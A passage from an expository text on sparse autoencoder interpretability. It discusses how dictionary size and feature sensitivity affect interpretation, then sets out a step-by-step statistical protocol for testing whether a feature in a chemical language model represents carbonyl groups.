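The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, and adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction. Larger dictionaries also merge concepts, which reduces the number of features active at once. For example, a large dictionary may have a single feature for blue squares where a small one uses separate features for "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues decomposed the features of a large dictionary, one for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

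A small chemical dictionary might similarly contain one carbonyl feature, while a large one might contain separate features for esters, amides and ketones. The F1 score of the best single carbonyl feature would then fall as the dictionary grew, even though the autoencoder had lost no information about carbonyls.

### Missing examples of the concept

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, so they don't see similar inputs that fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that also activate it. Of 1,347 Gemma features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of at most one half, including 23 with a sensitivity of at most one fifth. Human judges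 could not distinguish 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, so most of these failures were probably not caused by poorly matched texts.

Most features in that autoencoder were sensitive, but Tian and colleagues excluded 79 percent of their sample, including rare features and those that did not respond reliably to shortened examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely.

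Sensitivity is similar to recall, but it measures how well a feature covers inputs like those that already activate it. A feature that detects every ester and nothing else would have perfect sensitivity but poor recall for carbonyls. Chemists can measure recall directly because they can use a SMARTS pattern to label as many new molecules as they need.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the embeddings. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Chemists divide molecules in several useful ways, such as by functional group or by ring system, and none is the only correct one. A feature that reliably detects carbonyls in new molecules is a good detector even if other training runs do not find it.

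This defence works for detection and steering, but not for claims about how many concepts a model has or which ones it prioritises. Kendiukhov's count of biological concepts in Geneformer, for example, assumes that the dictionary's divisions exist in the model itself. d'Aquin and Klochko's proposal to treat unmatched units as possible missing concepts also depends on those units being stable across runs, since a unit that appears in only one run may be an arbitrary mixture. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting features from several runs and keeping those that recur. A dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built this way reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as an ordinary one.

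### A test for a carbonyl feature

Suppose a researcher believes one feature of a chemical language model represents carbonyl groups. Before looking at any activations, the researcher defines the concept with the SMARTS pattern [CX3]=[OX1], which matches a carbon with three connections, double-bonded to an oxygen with no other connections. This includes ketones, esters, amides and acids. The researcher also chooses a rule for setting the cut-off and a minimum F1. Making these choices first prevents the researcher from adjusting the definition to fit whatever the feature detects, though the choices alone don't support any claim about the feature.

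The researcher then splits the molecules into a selection set and a test set, keeping compounds that share a ring system or are otherwise closely related in the same set. To show that carbonyls are *decodable*, the researcher trains a linear probe on the selection set and evaluates it on the test set. The probe should outperform both the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and a simple predictor that receives only token counts and whether an oxygen is next to an = sign. A control task shows how much the probe can memorise.

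To show that a single feature is *aligned*, the researcher searches the dictionary for the feature with the highest F1 on the selection set. Chance can produce a good best match, as it did for the decision trees, so the researcher shuffles the carbonyl labels among the molecules and repeats the whole search 999 times. If r of these searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / 1,000.

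About half of PubChem molecules contain a carbonyl, so an always-active feature would score about 0.68 in every shuffled search. Shuffling also destroys trivial links, such as the one between carbonyls and the = sign. This lowers the shuffled searches' scores, so even a feature that only detects the = sign could beat them. The researcher should therefore run the same search on many frozen-encoder dictionaries and on autoencoders trained on the untrained model, then measure the chosen feature once on the test set, where it also has to beat the simple predictor.

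Repeating the search with five seeds and two dictionary sizes shows whether the alignment is specific to one dictionary. If every run contains a feature with a similar F1 that is active on the same molecules, the researcher can be more confident that the carbonyl feature comes from the model. If the larger dictionaries contain separate features for esters and amides, the model still distinguishes carbonyls, but the claim about a single feature holds only for the small dictionaries.

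Near-miss molecules test alignment further, because they separate carbonyls from the patterns that usually accompany them:

| Molecule | SMILES | Carbonyl? | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | CC(=O)C | Yes | The feature misses a simple ketone |
| Acetone, respelled | O=C(C)C | Yes | It depends on how the string is written |
| Dimethyl sulfoxide | CS(=O)C | No | It detects any double-bonded oxygen |
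| Allyl alcohol | C=CCO | No | It detects a double bond and an oxygen anywhere |
| Isopropanol | CC(O)C | No | It detects an oxygen on a side branch |

Allyl alcohol is particularly useful because it has exactly the same atoms as acetone. The full test should contain hundreds of such pairs, since a feature could get these five right by luck.

To show that the model *uses* the feature, the researcher needs an output that depends on carbonyls, such as predicted solubility. Replacing acetone's carbonyl group with CH₂ gives propane, so if the feature carries the information about the carbonyl that the model uses, setting it to zero should move the prediction for acetone towards the prediction for propane. The researcher should measure this change from the prediction made with the unmodified reconstruction, and compare it with the effect of zeroing other features that are active equally often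 and equally strongly on the same molecules. Features chosen without this matching would often be inactive on acetone, in which case setting them to zero would have no effect.

The *predictive* claim needs a measurement from outside the reference. Finding carbonyls in new molecules isn't enough, because the SMARTS pattern already identifies all of them. Infrared spectroscopy measures how fast a carbonyl bond vibrates, which varies with its surroundings: roughly 1,680 cm⁻¹ in many amides, 1,740 in esters and 1,800 in acid chlorides. The researcher could predict that the feature is stronger where the frequency is higher, then check this on measured spectra of compounds not used in the earlier steps. The feature would have to predict the frequency better than a rule based only on each group's type. If it did, chemists could learn something from its strength about the bond that the SMARTS pattern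 leaves out.
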